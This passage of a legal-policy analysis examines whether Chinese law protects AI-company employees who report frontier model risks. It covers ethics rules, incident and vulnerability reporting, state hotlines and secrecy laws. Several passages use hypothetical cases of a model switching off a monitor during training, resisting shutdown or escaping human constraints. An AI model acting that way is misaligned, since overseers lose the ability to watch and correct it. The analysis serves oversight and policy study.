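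If a model turns out, halfway through training, to be far better at cyberattacks than planned, the project leader must tell the committee. If the leader doesn't, an engineer can report a breach of a binding rule, where previously there might only have been a disagreement about risk. This duty is probably the most useful provision in current Chinese AI law for an employee who knows about a danger that breaks no other rule.

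The measures contain few rules on what happens after a report is made. They have no clause on keeping the whistleblower's identity secret, no ban on retaliation and no deadline for a reply. The company must ensure that its ethics committee can work independently, but it also appoints the committee and runs the internal channel. The measures leave penalties to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which has no penalty for retaliation.

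### What the company files before a release

The Interim Measures require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if its generative AI service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. Providers must also report illegal content their models produce and illegal uses they discover.

The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. TC260's standard for it lists 31 risks, nearly all of them about banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or harm to other people's rights. A developer can complete the file without stating how much its model would help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

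Judging by the standard's list of risks, the filing rules probably do not require a cyber-capability rating like the one altered in the example. A real engineer would therefore more often be in the worse position, where a manager altered an internal document and broke no filing rule.

The filing can also replace an outside check. Projects on the list of sensitive activities, which includes models able to influence public opinion, normally go to a government-organised panel of experts after the company's own ethics review. Under Article 26 of the ethics measures, a project may skip the panel if a filing procedure already includes ethical requirements. A public chatbot could well qualify for this exemption, and fewer people outside the company would then see its technical details.

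### Reporting an incident within hours

The CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one, so they cover every developer discussed here. Huld (2025) points out in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* that companies already had to report incidents under several laws, and that the measures mainly add procedures and deadlines. A company grades the incident itself on a four-level scale. It must report any incident above the lowest level, and an incident needs to pass only one threshold to qualify.

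| | Relatively serious | Serious | Extremely serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaked | over 1 million | over 10 million | over 100 million |
| People whose daily services suffered | over 100,000 | over 1 million | over 10 million |
| Direct economic loss | over 5 million yuan | over 20 million yuan | over 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | over 10 minutes | over 1 hour | over 6 hours |

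An ordinary company must tell the CAC's provincial office within four hours of learning of the incident, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). If the incident is serious or worse, the provincial office then has one hour to tell the national CAC, and it also notifies other departments in the province. Incidents involving critical information infrastructure, such as power or telecoms systems, must be reported within one hour to the police and the authority responsible for protecting that infrastructure. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office.

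The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's translation, require these reports to include the likely cause, possible further harm, the vulnerabilities involved and any clues about an attacker. The company can send the basic facts first. It must also file a full analysis, including who was responsible, within 30 days of resolving the incident.

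A company's contracts must require its security and maintenance suppliers to notify it of any incident. The company decides how to grade the incident, and the supplier helps the company report it.

Companies have some reason to report honestly. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan when neglect of its cybersecurity duties has grave consequences, such as a large-scale data leak. The people directly responsible can also be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan each. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) adds that late, false or missing reports bring heavier penalties if they lead to major harm, and that a company may get leniency if it had reasonable safeguards and reported promptly. In China Law Library's translation,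 the leniency extends to responsible individuals. An engineer in charge of incident response therefore has a personal interest in making sure the company files a truthful report.

Companies also have a reason not to report incidents. Huld warns that a report can set off an investigation into a company's other violations, as happened to the fashion house Dior. A manager deciding in the first four hours whether an incident is "ordinary" or "relatively serious" will know this, and outsiders will rarely be able to check the decision.

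For frontier AI, the larger problem is the definition of an incident. The event must already have harmed a network, an information system or its data, with a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Stolen weights would probably count, because the loss would easily exceed 5 million yuan. But a test in which a model gives good advice on a pathogen hasn't harmed anything yet, and neither has a model that switched off a monitor during training before somebody noticed. Early knowledge is most valuable in these cases, but the four-hour deadline doesn't apply to them.

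The measures also encourage individuals to report incidents, and the CAC's 12387 hotline accepts reports from both individuals and companies. The measures themselves offer individuals no reward and no protection from an employer.

### Software flaws and the Log4j case

Since 1 September 2021, China has had separate rules on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. A supplier that discovers a vulnerability in its product must verify it at once and report it to MIIT's platform within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. If the flaw comes from another organisation's component, the supplier must notify that organisation immediately, according to the law firm Garrigues. When MIIT's database opened, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described how it passes reports on to two other state bodies, including the national internet emergency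 centre.

The rules only encourage individuals who find a flaw to tell the product's provider. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* notes that providers must keep a channel open for these reports and store the records for at least six months. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, says companies may reward finders. The rules forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, according to G5 Cyber Security's *China’s New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021).

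Less than three months after the rules took effect, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs around the world use to log their activity. The flaw, one of the worst on record, let attackers take control of a computer remotely and scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Chen reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains Log4j, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. A timeline from HHS, the US health department, puts the first known attack on 1 December and the first repaired version on 5 December.

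Data Center Dynamics reported that MIIT heard about the flaw from a third party. In December, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats, and planned to reassess the partnership afterwards. The known penalty was fairly mild and applied to the company, not to Chen.

News reports described the offence differently. Reuters, as quoted by The Hacker News (2021), wrote that Alibaba Cloud "did not immediately report" the flaw to the regulator. The South China Morning Post wrote that the company had failed to report it to the government *first*. The difference matters because a company can report a flaw to the government promptly but still tell someone else first.

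The written rules require immediate notice to the maker of a faulty component and allow two days to notify MIIT, so the ministry need not be told first. The ban on telling foreigners has an exception for the maker. Chen's message to Apache was therefore allowed, and arguably required. Whether the two-day deadline applied to Alibaba Cloud is debatable, because Log4j was Apache's product. It would apply if Alibaba Cloud's own products contained the library, as much software did.

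The case suggests that practice is somewhat stricter than the text of the rules. MIIT was willing to embarrass one of China's largest technology companies because the ministry had to learn of a serious flaw from someone else. After that, a cautious compliance department would report a flaw to the ministry no later than it told the foreign maintainer. The case does not show that Chinese companies are barred from warning foreigners, since nobody is known to have objected to the message to Apache itself.

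If Alibaba Cloud had told MIIT within two days of Chen's message, the ministry would have known about the flaw nine days before a repaired version came out. Officials can use that knowledge to warn hospitals and banks, but a state could also use it to break into foreign systems.

An ordinary bug in the software that runs a model is clearly a vulnerability under these rules, but a jailbreak may not be, because it exploits how the model learned to respond rather than a mistake in a particular line of code. If MIIT treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, a Chinese engineer who found one that worked on every major model could tell each foreign developer about its own product, but could not give a foreign testing institute the full list of affected models before it became public.

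### What the current rules catch

The rules apply roughly as follows to the facts that AI insiders are likely to learn. These are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator might interpret the rules more broadly.

| What the insider knows | May an employee report it under Article 15? | Must the company tell the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders copied the model's weights | Yes | Yes, normally within four hours, if the loss passes a threshold |
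| The software that the company sells for running its models has an exploitable bug | Probably, if the company leaves it open | Yes, to MIIT within two days |
| An agent entered another company's network during a test | Probably | Unclear, because the incident measures mainly concern harm to a company's own systems |
| A model switched off a monitor during training | Doubtful | No, but the project leader must tell the ethics reviewers if the risk has changed |
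| A test shows that the model could help someone make a biological weapon | Doubtful | No clear duty, apart from the same internal notice |
| A manager altered a risk rating in an internal document | Doubtful | No, unless the rating belongs in a compulsory filing |

The rules work best where AI safety overlaps with ordinary computer security, and are weakest for dangerous capabilities and models that resist control, which are also the hardest for outsiders to detect.

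### Article 70 of the Model AI Law

Chinese legal scholars have drafted a provision that would deal with most of this. On 29 March 2025, a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 3.0 of its Model AI Law, an expert draft. Article 70 would protect people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations of law, and gives the deliberate distortion of security assessment results as an example, according to AI Safety in China. Developers, providers and users of AI would all have to run internal reporting systems, and the central departments in charge of AI would have to open dedicated channels for whistleblowers. Retaliation would be illegal and punishable.

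An engineer could use Article 70 to report every case in the table above. The altered rating is close to the drafters' own example, and a dangerous test result counts as a potential major harm even if the company has broken no rule. The engineer would also know where to send the report, without guessing which of several ministries might accept it.

An AI law, unlike a CAC measure, could also exempt employees from the secrecy laws when they have to reveal protected information to report a danger.

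*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, presents its whistleblower protection as a novel legal construct. The newsletter AI Safety in China thought the clause echoed proposals in California, so the drafters may have borrowed it. The newsletter considers the group influential, but the group's earlier drafts, from August 2023 and April 2024, did not include the clause.

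The official law is much less advanced. The National People's Congress put AI legislation on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has been published. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, according to the news site ifeng. Without a public draft, nobody outside the drafting process can tell whether the law will include an equivalent of Article 70. The "AI legislation" in the work plans might also turn out to be several narrow laws instead of one general one, and whistleblower protection could end up in any of them or in none.

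Other jurisdictions have enacted similar protections, though these also have gaps. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that late concessions limited these protections to select safety staff, although California's general statute still protects other employees who report violations of law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends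 the bloc's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, with protection for employees due from August 2026, and the European AI Office runs an online reporting tool. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists newer laws in New York and Illinois among those with whistleblower protections. A Chinese engineer can choose from more authorities than a Californian one under SB 53, and Article 15 covers cleaners and accountants as well as risk staff. But the Californian can report a danger even if no law has been broken, has a named office to report it to, and has a legal claim if the company retaliates.

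### Do China's leaders want to hear from insiders?

Chinese leaders have said fairly clearly that they want early warning of AI risks. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official summary called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China considered this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. Ten days earlier, in a published essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had named AI as a source of growing risk and called for stronger risk assessment and prevention.

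The tone became more urgent in 2026. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported in September that the best models' hacking abilities had changed how Beijing saw the danger, and that the spy agency's chief had warned of a threat to national security. In November an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

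If officials take this seriously, they have a strong reason to want reports from employees. The first sign of a model escaping its constraints would probably be a few odd lines in a training log, and the managers deciding whether to mention them would have a release date to meet. A confidential channel to the state would also suit the Chinese government, which prefers to deal with problems quietly and should find an engineer's private report much more acceptable than a newspaper story. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that AI safety problems "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China".

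However, none of these statements mentions employees. "Monitoring" and "early risk warning" can equally mean state laboratories that test released models, companies that file incident reports, or officials who watch a dashboard. Most of what the government has built so far is of this kind and relies on management to pass information on.

The dates also count against an optimistic reading. The incident measures, the amended Cybersecurity Law and the ethics rules all came out after the Politburo session. The drug regulator's notice of May 2025 had banned dismissing insiders, and the drafters could have copied that ban in a sentence or two. They also had Article 70 as a model for AI. The incident measures opened a hotline to individuals, and the ethics rules called for channels that a developer's staff can use, but neither included the ban.

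This may reflect who writes the rules. The CAC and MIIT deal with companies every day and hold them responsible for what happens on their networks, so placing a duty on the company is the obvious approach. Food and drug regulators learned to value insiders after years of scandals in which companies had concealed what their staff knew. Chinese AI regulators have not yet had a public scandal of that sort, and without one, or an order from above, they may see little reason to encourage engineers to bypass their managers.

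## What happens to a report made to a state hotline?

An engineer can bypass a manager by calling a state hotline with a five-digit number. China has many such hotlines, and five are plausible choices for someone at an AI company.

| Line | Run by | Main legal basis | Declared subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12377 | The CAC's reporting centre | Cybersecurity Law | Illegal and harmful online information, with an AI section since June 2026 |
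| 12339 | The MSS | Counter-Espionage Law and MSS rules of 2021 and 2022 | Espionage and other acts that endanger national security |
| 12315 | SAMR and local market regulators | SAMR's Order 20, in force since 1 January 2020 | Consumer disputes and violations of market rules |
| 12350 | Emergency management departments | Work Safety Law | Accident hazards and breaches of work safety rules |
| 12345 | Local governments | State Council policy documents and city rules | Almost any request to local government |

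The CAC's 12387 line for cybersecurity incidents is a sixth, narrow option. The CAC's explanation of the line gives a website belonging to the national internet emergency centre, so a report about stolen model weights should reach people who understand computer break-ins. The other lines serve a much wider public, and their operators can't be expected to know what a training run is.

### The AI section on 12377

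The CAC's reporting centre dates from 2004 and deals mostly with pornography, gambling, rumours and infringements of people's rights. People can report by phone, website, app or social media, and they don't have to register. In June 2026 the centre opened a section for AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) reprints the notice, which lists 14 kinds of problem.

Seven of them concern content, such as fake news, impersonation, vulgar or violent material, harm to minors, and AI remakes that distort classic works. The other seven concern AI services themselves:

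- failure to file a large model with the authorities
- weak safety and content filtering on an AI platform
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in the data a model learns from
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- use of AI for illegal activities
- poor safety management of open-source models

The state hotline's category for AI goes somewhat beyond content and misuse, but the list does not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control or falsified safety tests. An engineer could probably report a chatbot's advice on growing a virus under weak filtering, since it is a failed safeguard, as they could under the Cybersecurity Law. "Poor safety management of open-source models" might cover a company that released weights without its own required approval, though the notice doesn't define the phrase. A model that switched off a monitor during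 training fits none of the 14 listed items, and neither does an alarming test result for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

The notice offers no reward and no protection from an employer. It ties the section to a clean-up campaign against the misuse of AI, and doesn't say what happens to the section after the campaign ends. By July 2026 the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information as part of the campaign, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The CAC is willing to act against AI companies, but the totals don't show how many cases began with a tip, or how many of those tips came from employees.

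### Seventeen million reports a month

The 12377 system took in 17.619 million reports in October 2026, according to *今年10月全国受理网络举报同比下降9.4%* (王, 2026). The CAC's national centre handled 762,000 of them, local cyberspace offices handled 549,000, and websites and platforms handled the remaining 16.308 million themselves.

Companies dealt with about 93 percent of the reports. This makes sense for a rude video, which the platform can quickly delete. It would be very bad for an engineer who reported their employer through the employer's own app, because the complaint would go to the company it was about. The big commercial platforms handle most of the reports, including 14.417 million in August (王, 2026, *今年8月全国受理网络举报1797.2万件*). Several frontier developers, including Tencent and ByteDance, also run large platforms.

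Reporting directly to the national centre avoids this first problem, but the centre receives about 25,000 reports a day. None of the 14 categories is for insiders, so somebody has to notice that a report comes from a person who has read the training logs. The centre could also treat the report as an ordinary product complaint and ask the company to deal with it.

Outsiders can't measure how often that happens. *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*, a data series on the centre's monthly bulletins since October 2019, notes that China publishes no breakdown by category or platform. The number of reports about AI is therefore unknown, even since the new section opened.

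### A call to 12345 in Hangzhou

The official procedures for 12345 are more detailed and show how a report moves from one desk to the next. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, knows that an unreleased model gives very effective help with making a pathogen. The managers intend to release the model anyway, so the engineer calls the city's line.

The engineer is entitled to call the hotline. *杭州市 12345 市长公开电话管理办法* (杭州市人民政府, 2023), Hangzhou's rules in force since 1 February 2024, allow requests from people who want to protect the public interest as well as from those with a personal grievance. But the person who answers may work for a private contractor. In its opinions of 23 June 2025, the State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2025) lets local governments outsource answering calls, though not handling requests. The opinions require contractors to manage secrecy,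 but an engineer could reasonably hesitate to describe a secret model to a call centre.

The operator then sorts the request, and the engineer's report could fail at this stage. Under the 2025 opinions, operators process requests within the line's remit and pass emergencies to the police, fire or ambulance lines. They tell callers with a lawsuit or a disciplinary complaint which legal route to use. If a request involves state secrets, work secrets, trade secrets or personal information, they are supposed to give the caller an explanation. This rule may have been meant for people who ask officials for confidential documents, but its wording also covers an engineer who has unpublished test results, which are almost certainly trade secrets. An operator who applied it literally would turn away the callers with the best evidence.

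If the hotline accepts the request, a dispatcher assigns it to a department using a list based on statutes and official descriptions of each department's duties. The list may not cover a dangerous capability. In that case, the hotline's managers must bring the departments together and choose one to lead, if necessary with help from the offices that define government responsibilities. A department that thinks it has received the wrong case can object and send it back.

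Hangzhou's rules are unusually promising here because they let the city's coordinating body discuss disputes over responsibility, as well as urgent matters that laws and regulations don't yet clearly cover. The engineer's problem fits this description almost perfectly. But the coordinating body would first need to hear about the call, and it probably spends most of its time on more ordinary municipal problems.

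If a colleague also calls about the same model, the hotline may merge the two reports. Under the 2025 opinions, hotlines should in principle merge repeated requests to reduce duplicate work. That is sensible for a broken street light, but a second witness to a safety problem is valuable evidence, and a dispatcher who merged the calls might treat them as one person's complaint.

The department that gets the case will probably ask the company for an explanation. The company might reply that the model has a valid filing, or that its tests found no serious problem. The official could do little to check the second claim without technical staff and access to the logs. The company would also learn from the inquiry that somebody had talked. The hotline then follows up with the caller, presses the department to meet its deadline, and can escalate a case that the department handled badly. But a department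 can answer on time and correctly close a case under the rules without anybody having examined the model.

### Why 12315 may send the engineer to a county office

Under SAMR's Order 20, a caller to 12315 can make either a complaint or a report. In a complaint, a consumer asks the regulator to settle a dispute with a business. A report gives the regulator leads about a suspected violation, and any person or organisation can make one. The engineer should therefore insist on making a report. If the operator records the call as a complaint, the regulator will either reject it, because the engineer didn't buy anything, or try to mediate between the engineer and the company.

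The market regulator in Guizhou, a southwestern province, sets out its procedure in an interim workflow, *贵州省市场监督管理 12315 投诉举报过渡期工作流程（暂行）*. Staff first check whether the message meets the conditions for acceptance or registration, and whether it is a complaint, a report or both. They send complaints to the county-level regulator where the business operates, which may pass them on to its local branch. Reports on drug production, special equipment and a few other subjects go to provincial specialists, and all others go to city and county offices.

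The workflow's list of specialist subjects does not include AI, so a report on a frontier model would most likely go to generalists. County officials are used to checking shops and restaurants. They could handle a report of a false advertisement about a model's safety if the engineer supplied both the advertisement and the real test result, but they would struggle to judge whether an evaluation had been rigorous enough.

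The emergency management departments' 12350 hotline accepts reports of accident hazards, but like the work safety reward policy, it is meant for physical accidents. Its inspectors would take a report about dangerous batteries in a data centre, but they would probably refer a report about a model's biological knowledge to another department.

### The security line and its rewards

The MSS opened its hotline, 12339, in November 2015, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies* (2017). In April 2017 Beijing began offering up to 500,000 yuan for useful tips about spies. The city received nearly 5,000 tips within a year, according to ARC WATCHING's *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022), a Japanese business bulletin. That is far smaller than the CAC's figures, but it covers a single city almost a decade ago, and the MSS does not seem to publish national totals.

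National reward rules followed on 6 June 2022. *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023), by the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC, translates them in full. People can report by phone, website or letter, in person, or through another state body or their employer. They may stay anonymous, but must be identifiable to claim a reward. The tip has to name a clear target or give specific leads, add something the MSS didn't know, and prove true and useful.

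| Contribution to preventing, stopping or punishing the act | Reward |
|---|---|
| Some | Up to 10,000 yuan |
| Important | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan |
| Major, in a serious case | 30,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Exceptional, in a serious case | Over 100,000 yuan |

The MSS may give a certificate instead of money. It must start the reward procedure within 30 working days of confirming the tip and dealing with the reported act, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the investigation can take.

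According to a December 2025 China Central Television guide to the 12339 hotline, officers check whether a reported matter falls within the MSS's jurisdiction, investigate if it does, and may arrange to meet the caller. They report back only on matters that affect the caller's own vital interests, and only as far as state secrecy allows. The guide also tells callers to keep what they reported strictly secret. An engineer who tried 12339 first and heard nothing would therefore find it harder to take the same concern to a journalist or researcher.

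### Could the MSS act on an AI warning?

The state security hotline suits some AI warnings. If an employee suspects that a foreign intelligence service is copying model weights, the MSS is the obvious authority to tell. Its 2021 rules also invite reports of weak precautions against espionage, which could include a developer's failure to guard its weights well.

The MSS has advantages over a county office. If a tip raises a concern about counter-espionage precautions and a senior official approves an inspection, MSS officers can question staff, read documents, enter the premises and examine electronic equipment. The 2022 rules also provide for action against an employer that holds back an employee's report or retaliates against an employee who reported to the MSS, although they set no specific penalty.

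It is much less clear that the line would accept a warning about a model's behaviour. The rules concern *acts* that endanger national security, and when a model resists shutdown, there is no obvious culprit. Officially, national security includes technology and biosecurity, so an officer could take an interest in a model that helps people make pathogens. The minister's public warnings about AI make this somewhat more likely. Still, an engineer would rely on an officer's willingness to stretch the rules, and would draw the attention of the agency that investigates leaks.

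### The same number for reporting a colleague

A colleague who suspects the engineer of passing information abroad can also call 12339, and the rules suit that call far better. The colleague can name a person and an act, which officers can check against messages and travel records, and may earn a reward. Under Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, anyone who discovers espionage must report it promptly, whereas the Cybersecurity Law only gives people a right to report dangers to networks. Companies must also report suspicious circumstances, and the MSS can order them to correct their procedures if they report late or conceal something.

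A colleague may not know which disclosures the law treats as espionage, and the publicity around the hotline encourages people to call when they are unsure. CNN's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* (2022) describes nationalists who called commentators "walking 500k", meaning that reporting them as foreign agents would earn the old maximum reward. The MSS can punish deliberate fabrication, but a colleague who honestly misreads an engineer's emails to a foreign safety researcher is unlikely to be punished.

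This probably discourages disclosure even if nobody at an AI company ever makes such a call. An engineer who wants advice before reporting has to consider that the person they ask could report them first.

### How well do the lines work?

The 12315 platform in Pingdingshan, a city in Henan province, received 80,633 contacts in 2025, according to the city government's *2025 年河南省平顶山市 12315 平台投诉举报咨询数据分析报告*. Most were questions, 22,300 were complaints and 7,776 were reports of violations. Officials made 99.98 percent of their initial checks on complaints on time, settled about 58 percent of the accepted complaints by mediation and recovered 4.53 million yuan for consumers.

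The same document lists only 11,300 yuan in fines and confiscations. The city may record some penalties elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that its investigations fail. It does suggest that the hotline is much better at getting refunds than at uncovering serious wrongdoing, which is what an AI engineer needs it to do.

The central government has been fairly open about the problems with the 12345 hotline. In a 2020 guideline, the State Council complained that there were too many numbers, that calls didn't get through and that people had to try several offices. It ordered local governments to merge most hotlines by the end of 2021. Five years later, the General Office was still telling them to deal with departments that handle requests badly or shift responsibility to others. It also warned against setting unrealistic targets and chasing rankings, which can tempt officials to close cases quickly.

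Evidence from work safety is weaker than it looks. Liaoning's figure shows how many companies have internal reward schemes, but not how many hazards employees reported or how many accidents were prevented.

These hotlines work best when many people notice the same visible problem and a local official can check it. They might well catch a chatbot that harms children, because many parents would call about it. But only five people may know about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, and a local official can't see it by visiting the office. The 2025 opinions ask hotlines to spot early signs of risk and act on them, but software that looks for clusters of similar calls will not detect a warning made in a single call.

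## When does disclosing an AI risk become an offence?

An engineer who calls a hotline may be taking a legal risk, even if the call achieves nothing. In the earlier example, a test shows that an unreleased model gives very effective help with making a pathogen. Several Chinese secrecy laws could cover that result at once. Which ones apply depends partly on what the result contains, but mostly on who hears about it. Telling a regulator is by far the safest option. Posting the result on Chinese social media is riskier, and sending it to a foreign researcher could, in the worst case, lead to a charge that carries a life sentence or the death penalty.

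| Law | In force since | What it punishes | Penalties for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024 | 1 May 2024 | Leaking or mishandling classified information | Discipline at work, or up to 7 years under the Criminal Law if the leak stays in China |
| Criminal Law, Article 111 | 1 October 1997 | Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient | Normally 5 to 10 years, less in minor cases, and up to life or death in the gravest |
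| Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023 | 1 July 2023 | Espionage, including acts too minor to be a crime | For the minor acts, up to 15 days' detention and a fine |
| Criminal Law, Article 219 | 1 March 2021 | Serious infringement of trade secrets | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 10 in especially serious cases |
| Criminal Law, Article 219a | 1 March 2021 | Supplying trade secrets to a foreign recipient | Up to 5 years, or more than 5 in serious cases |
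| SAMR's trade-secret regulations | 1 June 2026 | Infringement of trade secrets, even if it is no crime | A fine of 100,000 to 5 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | 1 September 2021 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Article 29 | 1 January 2026 | Deliberately spreading rumours to disturb public order | Up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
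| Criminal Law, Article 291a | 1 November 2015 | Spreading invented reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies | Up to 7 years |
| Criminal Law, Articles 246 and 221 | 1 October 1997 | Inventing facts to defame a person or damage a company's reputation | Up to 3 years for defaming a person, 2 for harming a company |

### When is a test result a state secret?

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, information is a state secret only if it concerns national security or interests, an authority has classified it through the legal procedure, and knowledge of it is restricted to certain people for a set period (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). The law lists science and technology among the fields that can contain secrets, so information about a dangerous AI capability could qualify on subject matter.

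A private developer normally can't classify information as a state secret. Article 17 reserves that power for central, provincial and city-level state bodies and the organisations they authorise. A manager who stamps a test report "secret" creates a trade secret at most, and Article 22 forbids putting the official marking on anything that isn't a state secret.

The answer changes if the company ran the test for a classified project, such as a military one. An organisation that works on somebody else's state secret must carry the classification over to what it produces. A regulator could also classify its own report on the model after the company told it about the result. An engineer who had read that report would then be in far more legal danger than a colleague who had only run the test.

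Morrison Foerster likewise concludes that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. But an engineer at any other company can't be completely sure that a result isn't a state secret. The national or a provincial secrecy department decides unclear cases, and the same departments advise investigators after a suspected leak, so the engineer may get the official answer only after disclosing the result. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) criticised the discretion that such ambiguity gives prosecutors. It also noted that legislators had kept the broad definition of state secrets and passed the revision after two readings, while most laws get three.

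The revision also introduced "work secrets" into the law. Article 64 defines these as matters that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains while performing its functions. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would have "certain adverse effects". The 2023 draft described the harm more specifically, as obstructing the body's work or hurting national security or the public interest. The final article leaves the details to separate rules.

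A CAC official's notes on a developer's safety filing could easily be work secrets. A private company's own test log doesn't fit that category well, because the company was not performing a public function when it ran the test. Geopolitechs argued that the category mainly binds government staff, though it accepted that the wording is ambiguous. It saw the revision as clarifying the law more than increasing the risks for business.

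If a test result is a state secret, even an ordinary hotline call about it could break the law, because Article 29 forbids people to send state secrets by phone or internet without approved protection, or to mention them in private correspondence. The engineer would have to find an official cleared to hear the information and a secure way to deliver it. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) reported that detailed implementing rules apply from 1 September 2024.

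### Telling a regulator

For most AI staff, trade-secret law is the more immediate problem. SAMR's new regulations protect business information if it is not public, it has commercial value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) translates them. The regulations implement the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose latest revision took effect on 15 October 2025, according to SAMR's notice to local regulators.

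An embarrassing test result can be a trade secret. Article 7 expressly includes failed experimental data if it has real or potential value to the company. A record of which safeguards failed probably meets this condition, because a rival could use it to save months of work. Anyone who discloses such a record in breach of a confidentiality duty can be liable, including an employee who has nothing to gain.

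Under Article 15, disclosing a trade secret to a state body in accordance with the law is generally not an infringement if the purpose is to expose illegal acts, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. Reporting the pathogen result would fit this wording even if the company has broken no rule, so the exception is wider than the reward schemes. It is the closest thing to a public-interest defence in any of the laws in the table.

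The exception looked stronger in SAMR's draft of April 2025, which named employees and former employees among the people it protected and did not qualify the exception with "generally" or "in accordance with the law". The draft also excluded from protection any trade secrets that broke the law and harmed the public interest. SAMR dropped that exclusion and the reference to employees from the final Chinese text. An employee can still rely on the exception, because it doesn't limit who may make the disclosure. But a company's lawyers could argue that "in accordance with the law" requires some other law to authorise the report. The engineer's best replies are probably the right to report under Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law and the reporting channels in the AI ethics rules.

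Gathering the evidence may be riskier than handing it over. Under Article 10, downloading trade secrets or sending them to a personal mailbox, cloud drive or device without authorisation is an improper way of obtaining them. The exception in Article 15 covers disclosure and doesn't mention copying. An engineer who sends the logs to a personal mailbox and later gives them to the CAC could therefore have a defence for the disclosure but not for the copying. It is safer to describe the test from memory and tell officials which files to ask for, but this makes the report easier to dismiss, gives the company time to delete the files, and may not count as the "key evidence" that SAMR's reward scheme requires.

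The regulations are only a ministry measure, so they cannot override the Criminal Law, but a prosecutor would have an awkward case against anyone whose disclosure SAMR's rules excuse. Fines range from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and up to 5 million in serious cases, including those that endanger national or public interests. Actual fines have often been modest. Shanghai's market regulator handled 58 trade-secret cases in three years and imposed nearly 5 million yuan in fines, or about 86,000 yuan per case, according to GMT8 Press' *In the past three years, the supervisory department in Shanghai has handled* (2026). The offenders were often former employees or business partners.

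### Posting at home

The exception does not cover disclosure to the public. If the engineer posts the test result on Weibo or gives it to a Chinese journalist, this is an ordinary disclosure of a trade secret. The journalist could also be liable, since Article 14 covers third parties who publish material when they know or should know that an employee is breaching a duty.

Disclosing a trade secret is a crime in serious cases. Article 219 of the Criminal Law, reproduced in Wininger's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions*, covers disclosure in breach of a confidentiality duty. It doesn't require a profit motive and has no written exception for the public interest. An engineer's legal position is much better if the danger is visible in a model that anyone can use. If a public chatbot gives advice on pathogens, that fact is not a trade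 secret, because other experts could easily discover it.

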